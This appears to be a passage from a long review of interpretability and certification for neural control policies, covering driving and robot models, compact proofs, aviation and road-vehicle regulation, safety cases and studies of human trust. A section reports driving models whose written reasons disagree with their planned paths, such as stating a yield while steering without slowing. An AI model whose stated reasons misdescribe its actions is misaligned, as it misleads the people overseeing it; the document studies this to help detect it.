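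This work is at an early stage. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), no earlier study had systematically traced how changes to an instruction affect the computation inside the action-producing parts of vision-language-action models. The paper does this for two, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It also cites a study of five robot models in which averaging the activations over all positions in the input sequence destroyed information the models needed to act, although the averaged version still allowed an accurate reconstruction by the usual measure. A good reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee that an analysis tool has kept the information that matters for behaviour.

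### Starting from a verified property

A large network has too many activations to examine in every situation. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) uses model checking to choose which situations to examine. Its main example is a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. The model checker Storm confirms that the taxi is certain to complete one job, and also that it is certain to complete two. This produces 12 states for the first property and 206 for the second.

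A program then runs the network on each set of states and builds a *co-activation graph*. Every unit, including the inputs, is a node, and the link between two units shows how strongly their activations correlate across the states. PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, gives a unit a high rank if it has strong links to other highly ranked units.

For completing two jobs, the highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When Gross and Spieker cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25. They suggest that the taxi was choosing at random among four destinations. Since the policy makes no random choices, the taxi may instead have been driving to the same place every time, which would be right for one passenger in four. For completing one job, the top inputs were the fuel level, one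 coordinate of the destination and the number of jobs completed, and cutting their connections reduced the probability to zero.

They also classed 22 of the 206 states as critical, applying a threshold of 100 to the gap between the highest and lowest action scores, the same measure HIGHLIGHTS uses. In critical states, the top inputs included whether a passenger was on board, while in the others they included the taxi's horizontal position. But the clusters of correlated units overlapped by about 93%, so the network doesn't seem to have a separate part for critical decisions.

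An inspector could use the ranking to decide which inputs to test for errors. The number of completed jobs is a good candidate, because a policy that is given the passenger's destination shouldn't need it. The policy may have memorized a sequence of jobs. The inspector could feed the network a wrong count and run the model checker again.

The ranking needs more testing. Gross and Spieker don't report cutting low-ranked inputs for comparison, so the taxi might have failed without low-ranked ones too. During the first job, the number of completed jobs stays at zero until the end, so any correlation with that number depends on very few of the 12 states. Two units can also be correlated because both respond to a third, without either affecting the other.

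### Models that state their reasons

Some models produce a written explanation before they act. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1 generates a short text about the situation and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. An inspector can read the text without special tools, but it's useful as an explanation only if it reflects how the model chose the path.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticizes the texts that earlier driving models learned from. Some gave only vague advice, such as to drive cautiously. Others described the weather or the road without linking it to the car's action, or explained an action by something that happened later in the video. NVIDIA's labels instead name at most one decision about speed, such as yielding, and one about steering, such as changing lanes. They include only causes visible before the decision.

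This makes a stated reason easier to compare with a path. However, the labels explain what a car did in a recorded drive, so a model trained on them learns to write what a labeller would have written about the scene. That may have little to do with how the model chooses its own path.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses five checks to measure agreement. The description must match the camera image, the justification must follow from the description, and the chosen manoeuvre must follow from the justification. The path must then fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as judge. On a sample of 100 texts, its verdicts matched those of the majority of four human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

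The researchers applied the checks to about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. A model trained on labelled examples was consistent overall in 28% of cases. Further training that rewarded only accurate paths raised this to 43%, and training that also rewarded consistency raised it to 61%, with about 4% more error in the paths. The consistency reward came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's judgements. Since Gemini also scored the results, part of the gain may reflect a closer match to Gemini's scoring rather than better reasoning.

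Even if a model's stated reasons always agreed with its actions, that would not show that the reasons caused the actions. Suppose a car brakes behind another car at a red light, and its text gives the light as the reason. The part of the model that plans the path also receives the camera image, and it may be reacting only to the car in front. If so, the text and the path will agree as long as every red light in the test comes with a braking car ahead, and the error will appear only when the car reaches a red light with no car in front.

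A better test changes the text but not the image. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" and the car stays in its lane, the text was not controlling the path. If the car turns, the text can influence the path, but the model might still have chosen the original path without it. Foutter and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient, and consider such interventions generally impractical as a direct training target.

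A comparison of 200 outputs from two versions of Alpamayo, before and after reinforcement learning, found that the later version often planned a better path even when its stated reason was no better or worse. This suggests that the path depends only loosely on the stated reason, though the comparison doesn't show what else it depends on.

Another experiment used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 responded appropriately in its text in 17% of scenes and in its planned path in 15%, but it did both, with the path matching the stated reason, in only 4.6%. In one scene, it wrote that the car would yield to a cyclist but planned a path that steered without slowing down. The model trained for consistency reached 7.6%, which the paper presents as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between five scenes and three. None of the models had seen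 AI-generated images in training, so the low figures are little evidence of how they would drive on real roads.

For quality assurance, disagreement between a network's statements and its actions is therefore more informative than agreement. If a car speeds up when its stated plan is to brake, it has a fault somewhere, and an inspector can find such cases automatically.

### Has the analysis missed anything?

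Mini and colleagues checked whether the 11 channels were the only ones in the maze network that tracked the cheese. If so, editing them should have redirected the network as effectively as moving the cheese did. Moving the cheese worked better, so they concluded that the network also tracked it in ways they had not found. They could check this because they knew which goal to look for. A probe for the cheese would not reveal a third goal that nobody had suspected, and a probe may also miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated form than a weighted sum.

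A proof can deal with this problem by assuming the worst about everything the researchers do not understand. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024; a different Gross from the taxi study) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers give larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copy the number with the most weight.

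Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Someone who knows how the network is built can check only inputs with at most three different numbers, because if the network gets the relevant ones right, it must also be right on the mixed inputs related to them. An even shorter proof uses the full account of how the network finds the largest number.

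| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's structure | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full account of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

All three guarantees are correct, and the networks are equally good. The lowest figure is much too low because the account describes the mechanism only approximately, and the proof has to cover the worst case, in which none of the small deviations cancel. For example, 100 deviations of 0.1 with random signs mostly cancel and usually add up to no more than about 1, but the proof has to allow for a total of 10.

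An incomplete explanation thus weakens the guarantee instead of giving false reassurance, an advantage that no probe or saliency map has. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for testing explanations found by other methods. But a guarantee of 70% accuracy would be useless for approving a network that is right 99.9% of the time, and these networks have only one layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later proofs covered networks for modular addition and similar tasks. People still had to write these proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

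Verification tools can take over some of this work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that search for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour, and prove that it agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. The rest of the network therefore cannot cause exceptions to the circuit's behaviour in that region. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the region, and a person can still misunderstand what the circuit does.

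## What do safety standards and regulators ask for?

A proof, a crash map or an analysis of a network's internals helps get a policy approved only if an authority accepts it as evidence. As of October 2026, none of the main rules and standards for aircraft and cars requires that a person be able to follow a network's calculation. European aviation guidance comes closest, because under it developers should explain a system to the people who use, approve or investigate it. Other documents mostly require a convincing argument that the system is safe and let the developer choose the evidence.

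In aviation, the main documents come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. The two standards bodies are writing a joint standard on machine learning. Road vehicles have two voluntary standards and a new United Nations regulation. The European Union's AI Act covers many other uses.

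| Document | Status in October 2026 | Is an explanation required? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Guidance; Issue 02 from March 2024, draft Issue 03 from June 2026 | Yes, for users, developers, authorities and investigators |
| EASA rule proposal (NPA 2025-07) | Draft from November 2025, not yet law | Yes, following the AI Act |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (SAE and EUROCAE) | Still under development in June 2026 | Nothing binding yet |
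| FAA roadmap | Plan from July 2024, not binding | No, but pilots must understand how the system behaves |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Voluntary, from December 2024 | Optional evidence |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Voluntary, first issued in 2020 | Optional evidence |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (automated driving) | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | Optional evidence |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, for users and human overseers |

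### Aviation in Europe

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes explainability as part of the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation should suit the situation. A pilot with seconds to respond to a collision warning needs to know which way to turn and whether a sensor has failed, while an accident investigator with months to work needs a record of the network's inputs and actions.

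The concept paper distinguishes operational explainability, which is for the person using the system, from development and post-operational explainability, which is for developers, certifiers and investigators. An applicant has to list who needs an explanation, what they need it for and which method will provide it.

Good test results do not remove this duty. EASA recommends considering assurance, explainability and human oversight together rather than as separate checklists. However, it may not require qualification of a software tool that an aviation company uses in its own work if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. By the same reasoning, a company that used a language model to write a controller might not have to explain the language model if it fully verified the controller.

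The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has already applied its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. General rules will take longer. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September. A second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation.

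EASA's first proposal would leave out many neural policies. It covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which excludes aircraft that fly without human involvement. It also leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are within the proposal's technical scope because they were trained to copy a table of advice, which is supervised learning. A network with the same weights would be outside that scope if it had been trained on rewards.

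EASA has begun to fill these gaps. In June, EASA (2026) announced that the draft Issue 03 of its concept paper adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard is also late. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation to the FAA, gives June 2026 as the target publication date, but EUROCAE's annual report that month (EUROCAE, 2026) still listed the standard as under development. According to EUROCAE, the working group plans to complete a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027.

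### Aviation in the United States

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, which nobody can do for a network that learned its task. The FAA still expects existing regulations to be adequate for networks that stop learning before they enter service. These regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and developers to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. The FAA does not conclude that developers must find a way to explain the network.

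The FAA lists explainability as a topic for research. It also proposes an industry standard for validating some algorithms as black boxes, from their inputs and outputs alone, where that is adequate. However, it wants pilots to understand well how automation normally works and how it can fail. Pilots can learn this from training and manuals without knowing the network's internals.

The roadmap cites a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation does not affect the certification rules, which are older and have a separate legal basis.

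Together with NASA, the FAA is studying an alternative to tracing software line by line. Developers would argue that a system has three "overarching properties":

- *Intent*: the stated requirements capture what people want from the system.
- *Correctness*: the system meets those requirements.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the system that the requirements do not call for is harmless.

The steel-mill controller that repeated a useless command until its passes ran out did not satisfy the intent property, because nobody had required it to make progress. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Analysing a policy's internals might help most with innocuity, if it can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the overarching properties to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway.

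### Road vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185. Countries in the underlying agreement have six months to object, so it cannot take effect before late December.

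The regulation requires a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A related UN text takes the same approach and is also open to countries, such as the United States, that do not take part in the UN's system of mutual approvals. That text does not prescribe a single performance measure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that both drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

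A manufacturer could include an explanation of its network in the safety case or rely on other evidence. But a low crash rate from a simulator is not enough by itself. The draft guidance on the two texts, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible, so a crash map made with deep statistical model checking would need evidence that the simulated road resembles the real one.

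UL 4600 also requires a safety case. It lists topics that the case has to address, including machine learning, but leaves the methods largely to the developer. ISO/PAS 8800 deals more specifically with AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements, training data, system design and the evidence for an assurance argument. An explanation can be part of the evidence under either standard, but neither requires the network to be readable.

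### The AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

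Neither article requires these people to understand the network's calculations. Suppose a neural policy controls a city's traffic lights. Clear instructions, a display of detected faults and a way to return to a fixed schedule might be enough, if staff can use them to recognize and stop a malfunction. A proof that conflicting lights are never green at the same time could not replace these tools, because staff would still need to know what to do when a sensor fails.

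An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses that includes safety components for managing road traffic, and on 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products such as lifts.

Articles 13 and 14 apply only indirectly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws. The European Commission must take their requirements into account when it writes rules under those laws. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the Act that contains both articles.

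### One branch of a safety case

A developer might report that a car had no crashes in 10,000 simulated runs. In a safety case, the developer also has to explain why those runs represent real driving conditions, what crash rate is acceptable and what happens if an assumption is wrong. To do this, the developer divides the main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

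AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, helps developers build the machine learning part of a safety case. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. The method mainly addresses supervised learning, so for a policy trained on rewards, the developer also has to justify the simulator and the reward function.

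A hypothetical shuttle drives a fixed route at up to 6 metres per second. Twice a second, a neural policy decides whether to accelerate, keep its speed or brake. One branch of the shuttle's safety case concerns collisions with stationary obstacles.

The engineers claim that the shuttle stops before any stationary obstacle that its sensors detect from at least 12 metres away. Stopping depends on the sensors, the network and the brakes, so each needs its own part of the argument.

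At its full speed of 6 metres per second, the shuttle covers 3 metres before the next decision. If the brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second, it needs another 6² / (2 × 2) = 9 metres to stop. The network must therefore brake fully whenever an obstacle is less than 12 metres away. If the sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the network must brake fully whenever the *measured* distance is below 12.5 metres.

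The engineers show that the simulator included different kinds of obstacles along the whole route, and that they kept the final test scenes out of training. They also explain why the reward did not encourage the shuttle to pass too close to obstacles.

A proof is suitable evidence here. A verification tool checks every measured distance up to 12.5 metres and every speed up to 6 metres per second, with all permitted values of the other inputs. If the proof succeeds, more test runs add almost no support for the claim that the network meets this requirement. The branch can still fail if wet leaves weaken the brakes or the sensors miss an obstacle, so the claims about braking and sensing need evidence from real brakes and sensors.

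A proof of this kind cannot cover people who step out at close range, because the shuttle sometimes cannot stop in time. For this hazard, the engineers might claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such encounters end in a collision at each of 200 places on the route. If no simulated run ends in a collision, about 3,000 runs give 95% confidence in the claim for one place, and about 8,300 runs per place give 95% confidence for all 200 together. A *failure map* is useful for this claim because it shows where the claim fails. If only one blind corner exceeds the limit, the operator can reduce the speed there, and the engineers can repeat the runs at the lower speed.

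An *explanation* supports a different claim, that the engineers tested the conditions that affect the network's behavior. Suppose an analysis of the network's internals suggests that the shuttle slows at crossings because of the painted stripes rather than the people. The estimated collision rate may still be correct for crossings with fresh paint, but the simulations no longer support that estimate for crossings where the paint has worn away. The engineers should repeat the runs without stripes and use the new results as evidence. An analysis that finds nothing suspicious adds less support, because it may have missed something.

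If a remote supervisor can stop the shuttle, the safety case must also show that supervisors notice problems in time. An explanation on their screen might help, but the engineers would need to test with supervisors whether it does.

They could also add a short conventional program that applies the 12.5-metre rule whenever the network fails to. The safety of this branch would then depend on a program that reviewers can read, so it would not require a proof or an explanation of the network. The FAA asks why a backup that guarantees safety shouldn't be used as the main system. Here, the backup can't replace the network because the rule only determines when the shuttle brakes, while the network also has to get passengers to their stop.

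### A trial of formal methods

In a project called ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, examined how formal methods could support approval. According to EASA, the project addressed stability requirements for the learning algorithm and the trained model. A trained model is stable if small changes in its inputs do not cause large changes in its output.

The practical example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. Suppose, with invented figures, that it estimates 400 hours for a worn part. A stability requirement might allow the estimate to change by at most 10 hours when each sensor reading changes by up to 1%. A proof that the network meets this requirement would cover every combination of such changes.

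The report appeared in April 2023. Collins Aerospace (2023) writes that one of the project's goals was to propose formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for a set of key certification objectives. Collins had a commercial interest in this goal, and its slides also mention "positioning Collins as a tech leader". EASA writes on its page about a later research project that the report identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives.

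ForMuLA is good evidence that a regulator takes such proofs seriously, but it was a research partnership, not a product approval. Its example was also easier to verify than a neural policy, because an estimate of remaining life does not determine the next sensor reading. One example in the later project, ACAS Xu, is much closer to a policy.

The proofs also addressed the stability requirements, not the separate explainability requirements. Under EASA's framework, they can replace some testing, but a developer would still have to explain the system to those who need an explanation.

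### Should an explanation be compulsory?

Industry opinion is divided on how much certification depends on explainability. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls explainability crucial for trust and certification. Ford, an interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, takes the opposite view: "We verify each feature by its behavior and its effect on system safety". He adds that pilots do not care whether a function uses a neural network, as long as it works and alerts them when it fails.

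Supporters of requiring explanations can point out that tests cover only the conditions someone thought of. The maze network that sometimes headed for the corner instead of the cheese did well as long as the cheese was near that corner. If explanations are optional, a developer under time pressure may never look for such a dependence.

Some developers make explanation a goal in itself. The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the UK air navigation provider NATS have trained a reinforcement learning agent to manage air traffic in a simulation of London's airspace. Explainability is the assurance goal in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, an assurance case study of this agent.

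The main objection to requiring explanations is that developers could comply with explanations that help no one. In Atari experiments by Atrey and colleagues, heat maps looked informative but hardly changed when the network's play got worse. A strict requirement could also favour a readable policy that performs worse, as decision trees did on the harder control tasks.

A requirement can avoid the first problem if it specifies what readers must be able to do with the explanation. For example, a regulator could require supervisors to predict correctly, in 95% of test scenes, whether the shuttle will stop. A plain warning light might meet this requirement even though a decorative heat map probably would not. Such a requirement makes sense for people who have to intervene, because they cannot tell from a low failure rate when the next failure is about to happen.

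A duty to keep records is more important for investigators than a duty to explain decisions. If the shuttle stores the network's inputs and the exact version of its weights, investigators can run the network again after a crash and test whether a different input would have made it brake. Without these records, they can't check whether a written reason for a decision was correct.

The case for requiring an explanation is weakest when the certifier has a complete proof and good evidence for the proof's assumptions, as with the shuttle's braking rule. It is stronger for a policy that drives from camera images, because a proof can't cover every scene and testers won't think of every unusual one. But explanations of such large networks are also the hardest to check. The case for making certifiers demand them depends on whether they reveal faults that the same effort spent on testing would miss.

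## How far can interpretability justify trust in an autonomous system?

A passenger or licensing authority has *warranted trust* in an autonomous system when they rely on it only as much as its reliability justifies. People who trust a system too much can leave a bad policy in charge, and people who trust it too little can take over from a good one. An explanation that increases people's trust in a policy is therefore an improvement only if the policy deserves more trust.

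### Raising trust and matching it to reliability

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes trust as a belief that a system will keep a specific "contract", held by someone who accepts the risk that it won't. A passenger could trust the shuttle to keep one contract, such as stopping for obstacles, but not another, such as arriving on time.

They also hold that trust is warranted only if it results from the system's ability to keep the contract, so that a change in this ability would change the trust. If passengers trust the shuttle because of its well-designed screen, they would trust it just as much with a worse policy behind the same screen. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the present policy is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise holds that trust can be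 appropriate to a system without being warranted.

This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the policy better or worse, and measure trust again. The more trust changes with the policy's quality, the more of it is warranted.

Many studies measure trust only by collecting ratings. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated explanations of a group of agents 4.38 on average for confidence that the agents would act as explained, and 4.75 for reliability. *CausalXRL* describes these ratings as a strong level of trust, but they don't show whether participants would have rated worse agents lower. Qian and colleagues include a "trust calibration task" in which people watch clips of a network and its readable imitation and rate both on a five-point scale. Equal ratings would be a good result only if the two policies were equally reliable.

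Measures of people's behavior are more informative. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where a person's initial decision differs from the AI's. It defines *over-reliance* as the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to, and *under-reliance* as the share of the AI's right answers that the person rejects.

In an invented example, a supervisor disagrees with the shuttle's policy in 100 situations. The policy is right in 80 and wrong in 20. Without an explanation, she accepts its choice in 60 of the 80 and in 5 of the 20, so her rates of under-reliance (rejecting a correct choice) and over-reliance (accepting a wrong one) are both 25%. With an explanation, she accepts 76 of the 80 and 15 of the 20. Under-reliance falls to 5%, but over-reliance rises to 75%. Her correct decisions increase from 75 to 81, so the explanation would look like a success in a study that reported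 only accuracy. If a needless takeover takes a few seconds and a missed mistake can injure someone, the explanation has made the shuttle more dangerous.

### Showing people where the policy's choice matters

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tested whether people supervise a policy better after seeing how it acts in a few important states. They call a state critical if the network's highest action score exceeds its average score by more than a threshold:

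max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t.

Suppose braking scores 60 and the other eight accelerations score −40. The average is about −29, so the highest score exceeds it by 89. If eight accelerations score 60 and only one scores −40, the difference is 11. The definition therefore gives more importance to states in which few actions are good. HIGHLIGHTS, which subtracts the lowest score from the highest, would give both states an importance of 100.

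The first experiment used the video game Pong and 72 people recruited online. Some participants learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. The others saw a handmade set of critical states, which was either correct or contained one kind of error. People who saw the policy take a wrong action reported significantly less trust than those who saw the correct set. But leaving out an important kind of state did not significantly lower reported trust. Such an omission suggests that the policy never learned to recognize a danger, but people have to notice that a picture is missing.

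The second experiment used a simulated highway and two trained networks. One crashed about once in 700 steps and the other, which had less training, about once in 640. The weaker network also failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one handled. Sixty people saw either ten critical states of each network, a one-minute drive, or randomly chosen states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in particular situations.

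Participants who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker network than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. The critical-states group also gave the better network higher trust ratings, but not significantly so, and a study that relied on ratings might therefore have missed the effect.

This is good evidence that a well-chosen display can help people match their trust to a system's reliability, with two reservations. Participants said what they would do but never took over a moving car. Seeing the critical states also made people less inclined to take control, whichever network was driving. Some of this extra trust may have been misplaced, because the question covered only dangerous situations and the weaker network failed in some of them.

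Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but treats odd states as critical. They suspect it will fail in unfamiliar conditions and that people therefore should not trust it.

### Do people notice the mistakes of a transparent model?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

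The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. Both versions made the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better by adopting the model's estimate.

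To test error detection, the study used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who did not.

The third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before learning that a model existed, found no such difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the strange floor plan, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants about the unusual combination of rooms. Participants who saw the weights did worse again without the warning, but the difference essentially disappeared with it.

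The participants were not experts, and judging house prices is very different from supervising a shuttle, where conditions change and a supervisor may have only two seconds to respond. But time pressure would probably make distraction worse, so the result is a reason to test any display of a policy's reasoning before giving it to supervisors. A simple warning that the current state is unlike those in training may help more than such a display.

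Transparency did help the researchers. They chose an apartment with too many bathrooms because the $350,000 weight showed them where the model would go wrong, and they acknowledge that this would have been harder with a black box. A readable model therefore helped people who had time to search for faults, although it hindered those using it on one case at a time.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

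A passenger may also take the presence of an explanation as proof that a system is competent. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people did this. In a neuroradiology study it describes, detailed and fluent explanations from the language model GPT-4 led readers to defer to it even when its recommendation was wrong.

How explanations are presented affects how much they help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with the explanation before deciding. It also cites 2023 work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that explanations improve decisions when they show where and why an AI might fail. Both results fit the apartment experiments, where people did better if they first made their own estimate or received a warning.

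People can also learn how far to trust a system without an explanation of its reasoning. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly saw an AI's stated confidence and then found out whether the AI was right. They learned to correct for an overconfident AI, an underconfident one, and even one that was less accurate when its stated confidence was higher.

Supervisors need frequent feedback to learn from experience when a system is likely to fail. A supervisor who sees one serious failure in a career cannot learn this way which situations precede such failures. For rare failures, somebody has to supply the information in another form, such as a measured failure rate for the current road and weather. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether measured rates would help people match their trust to a system's reliability better than an AI's own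 statements of confidence would.

### Experiments with agents and automated cars

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested an explanation for a reinforcement-learning agent that always fails. They trained the agent to make coffee in a simulated kitchen that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object.

The explanation is a picture of what the kitchen should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second model on recordings in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. If a user thinks the agent should have picked up the milk, this model generates the state that would have come before that action. The user can compare it with the real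 kitchen and see that the agent would have picked up the milk if the cow had been somewhere else.

Seventy people watched four failures and chose the cause of each from 16 combinations of an object and a description. Those who saw the generated pictures reported a lower mental workload and were right in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for those who didn't see them. On the hardest task, where the missing object wasn't needed for the recipe, their accuracy was 27%, compared with 3% for the others.

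The pictures also raised trust (p ≈ 0.034), although the agent had failed in every scenario. Singh and colleagues count this as a success, but it looks more like a warning, because people who understood the failures better had good reason to distrust the agent in a changed kitchen. A more favourable reading is that some participants may have been rating the error reports, which were useful, since one item in the trust survey asks whether people are wary of "the tool". The experiment cannot separate these two readings, because all participants saw agents that failed.

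Explanations can also help people predict what an agent will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the paper's method as with the three alternatives, one of which was no explanation. Prediction accuracy is closer to what a supervisor needs than a trust rating, but a person can predict an action correctly without recognizing that it is dangerous.

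In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied wrong explanations by showing 232 people videos of an automated car in a simulator. Each participant saw the same correct driving with an accurate explanation, with one that gave a wrong reason, and with one that gave both a wrong action and a wrong reason. For a car that brakes for a pedestrian, the wrong reason was that a cyclist was crossing, and the wrong action was that the car was merging right.

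| | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort with relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Confidence in the driving fell by almost half although the driving had not changed. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, this distrust is unwarranted because the text caused it, not the car's ability to drive. Yet passengers have some reason to worry when the text describes a pedestrian as a cyclist. The error may point to a fault in how the driving system recognizes people if that system also produced the text, but it reveals little about the driving if a separate program did. Passengers can't tell which is the case, and even developers find it hard to establish the link between a driving model's stated reasons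 and its path.

These results seem to conflict with the neuroradiology study, in which people accepted wrong recommendations. The results probably differ because anyone can see whether a pedestrian is crossing, while few people can check a brain scan. Kaufman and colleagues chose driving partly because ordinary people can spot such errors. If so, over-reliance is most likely when users cannot check an explanation against what they see, as with most statements about a policy's internal workings.

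### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions because any explanation of one must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so the original would be unnecessary. An interpretable model avoids this mismatch because people can inspect the model that makes the decision.

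Readability also lets people catch errors outside the model. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It relies on more than 130 pieces of information, and a typing error in one can change the score without the defendant or judge noticing. Either could check the entries and the arithmetic if the score came from a few visible rules.

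Rudin argues that readable models often perform as well as black boxes. She reasons that, for many problems, many different models perform about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. For example, a model with a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. One of her proposals would put the burden of proof on developers by barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

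This rule is convincing for the shuttle's braking decision, which depends on distance and speed. It is less convincing for a policy that drives from camera images, because readable policies have lost a lot of performance on harder control tasks. Rudin's rule would permit a black box there, but only after the developer had seriously tried to find a readable alternative.

The apartment experiments used the kind of model that Rudin recommends, yet seeing its weights made people worse at catching its mistakes. Her supporters can answer that a developer who reads the weights would find and fix the bathroom problem before any user encountered it. This is a good answer if developers do read their models carefully, but the advantage then comes from their review rather than from showing the model to users.

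### The case for demonstrated reliability

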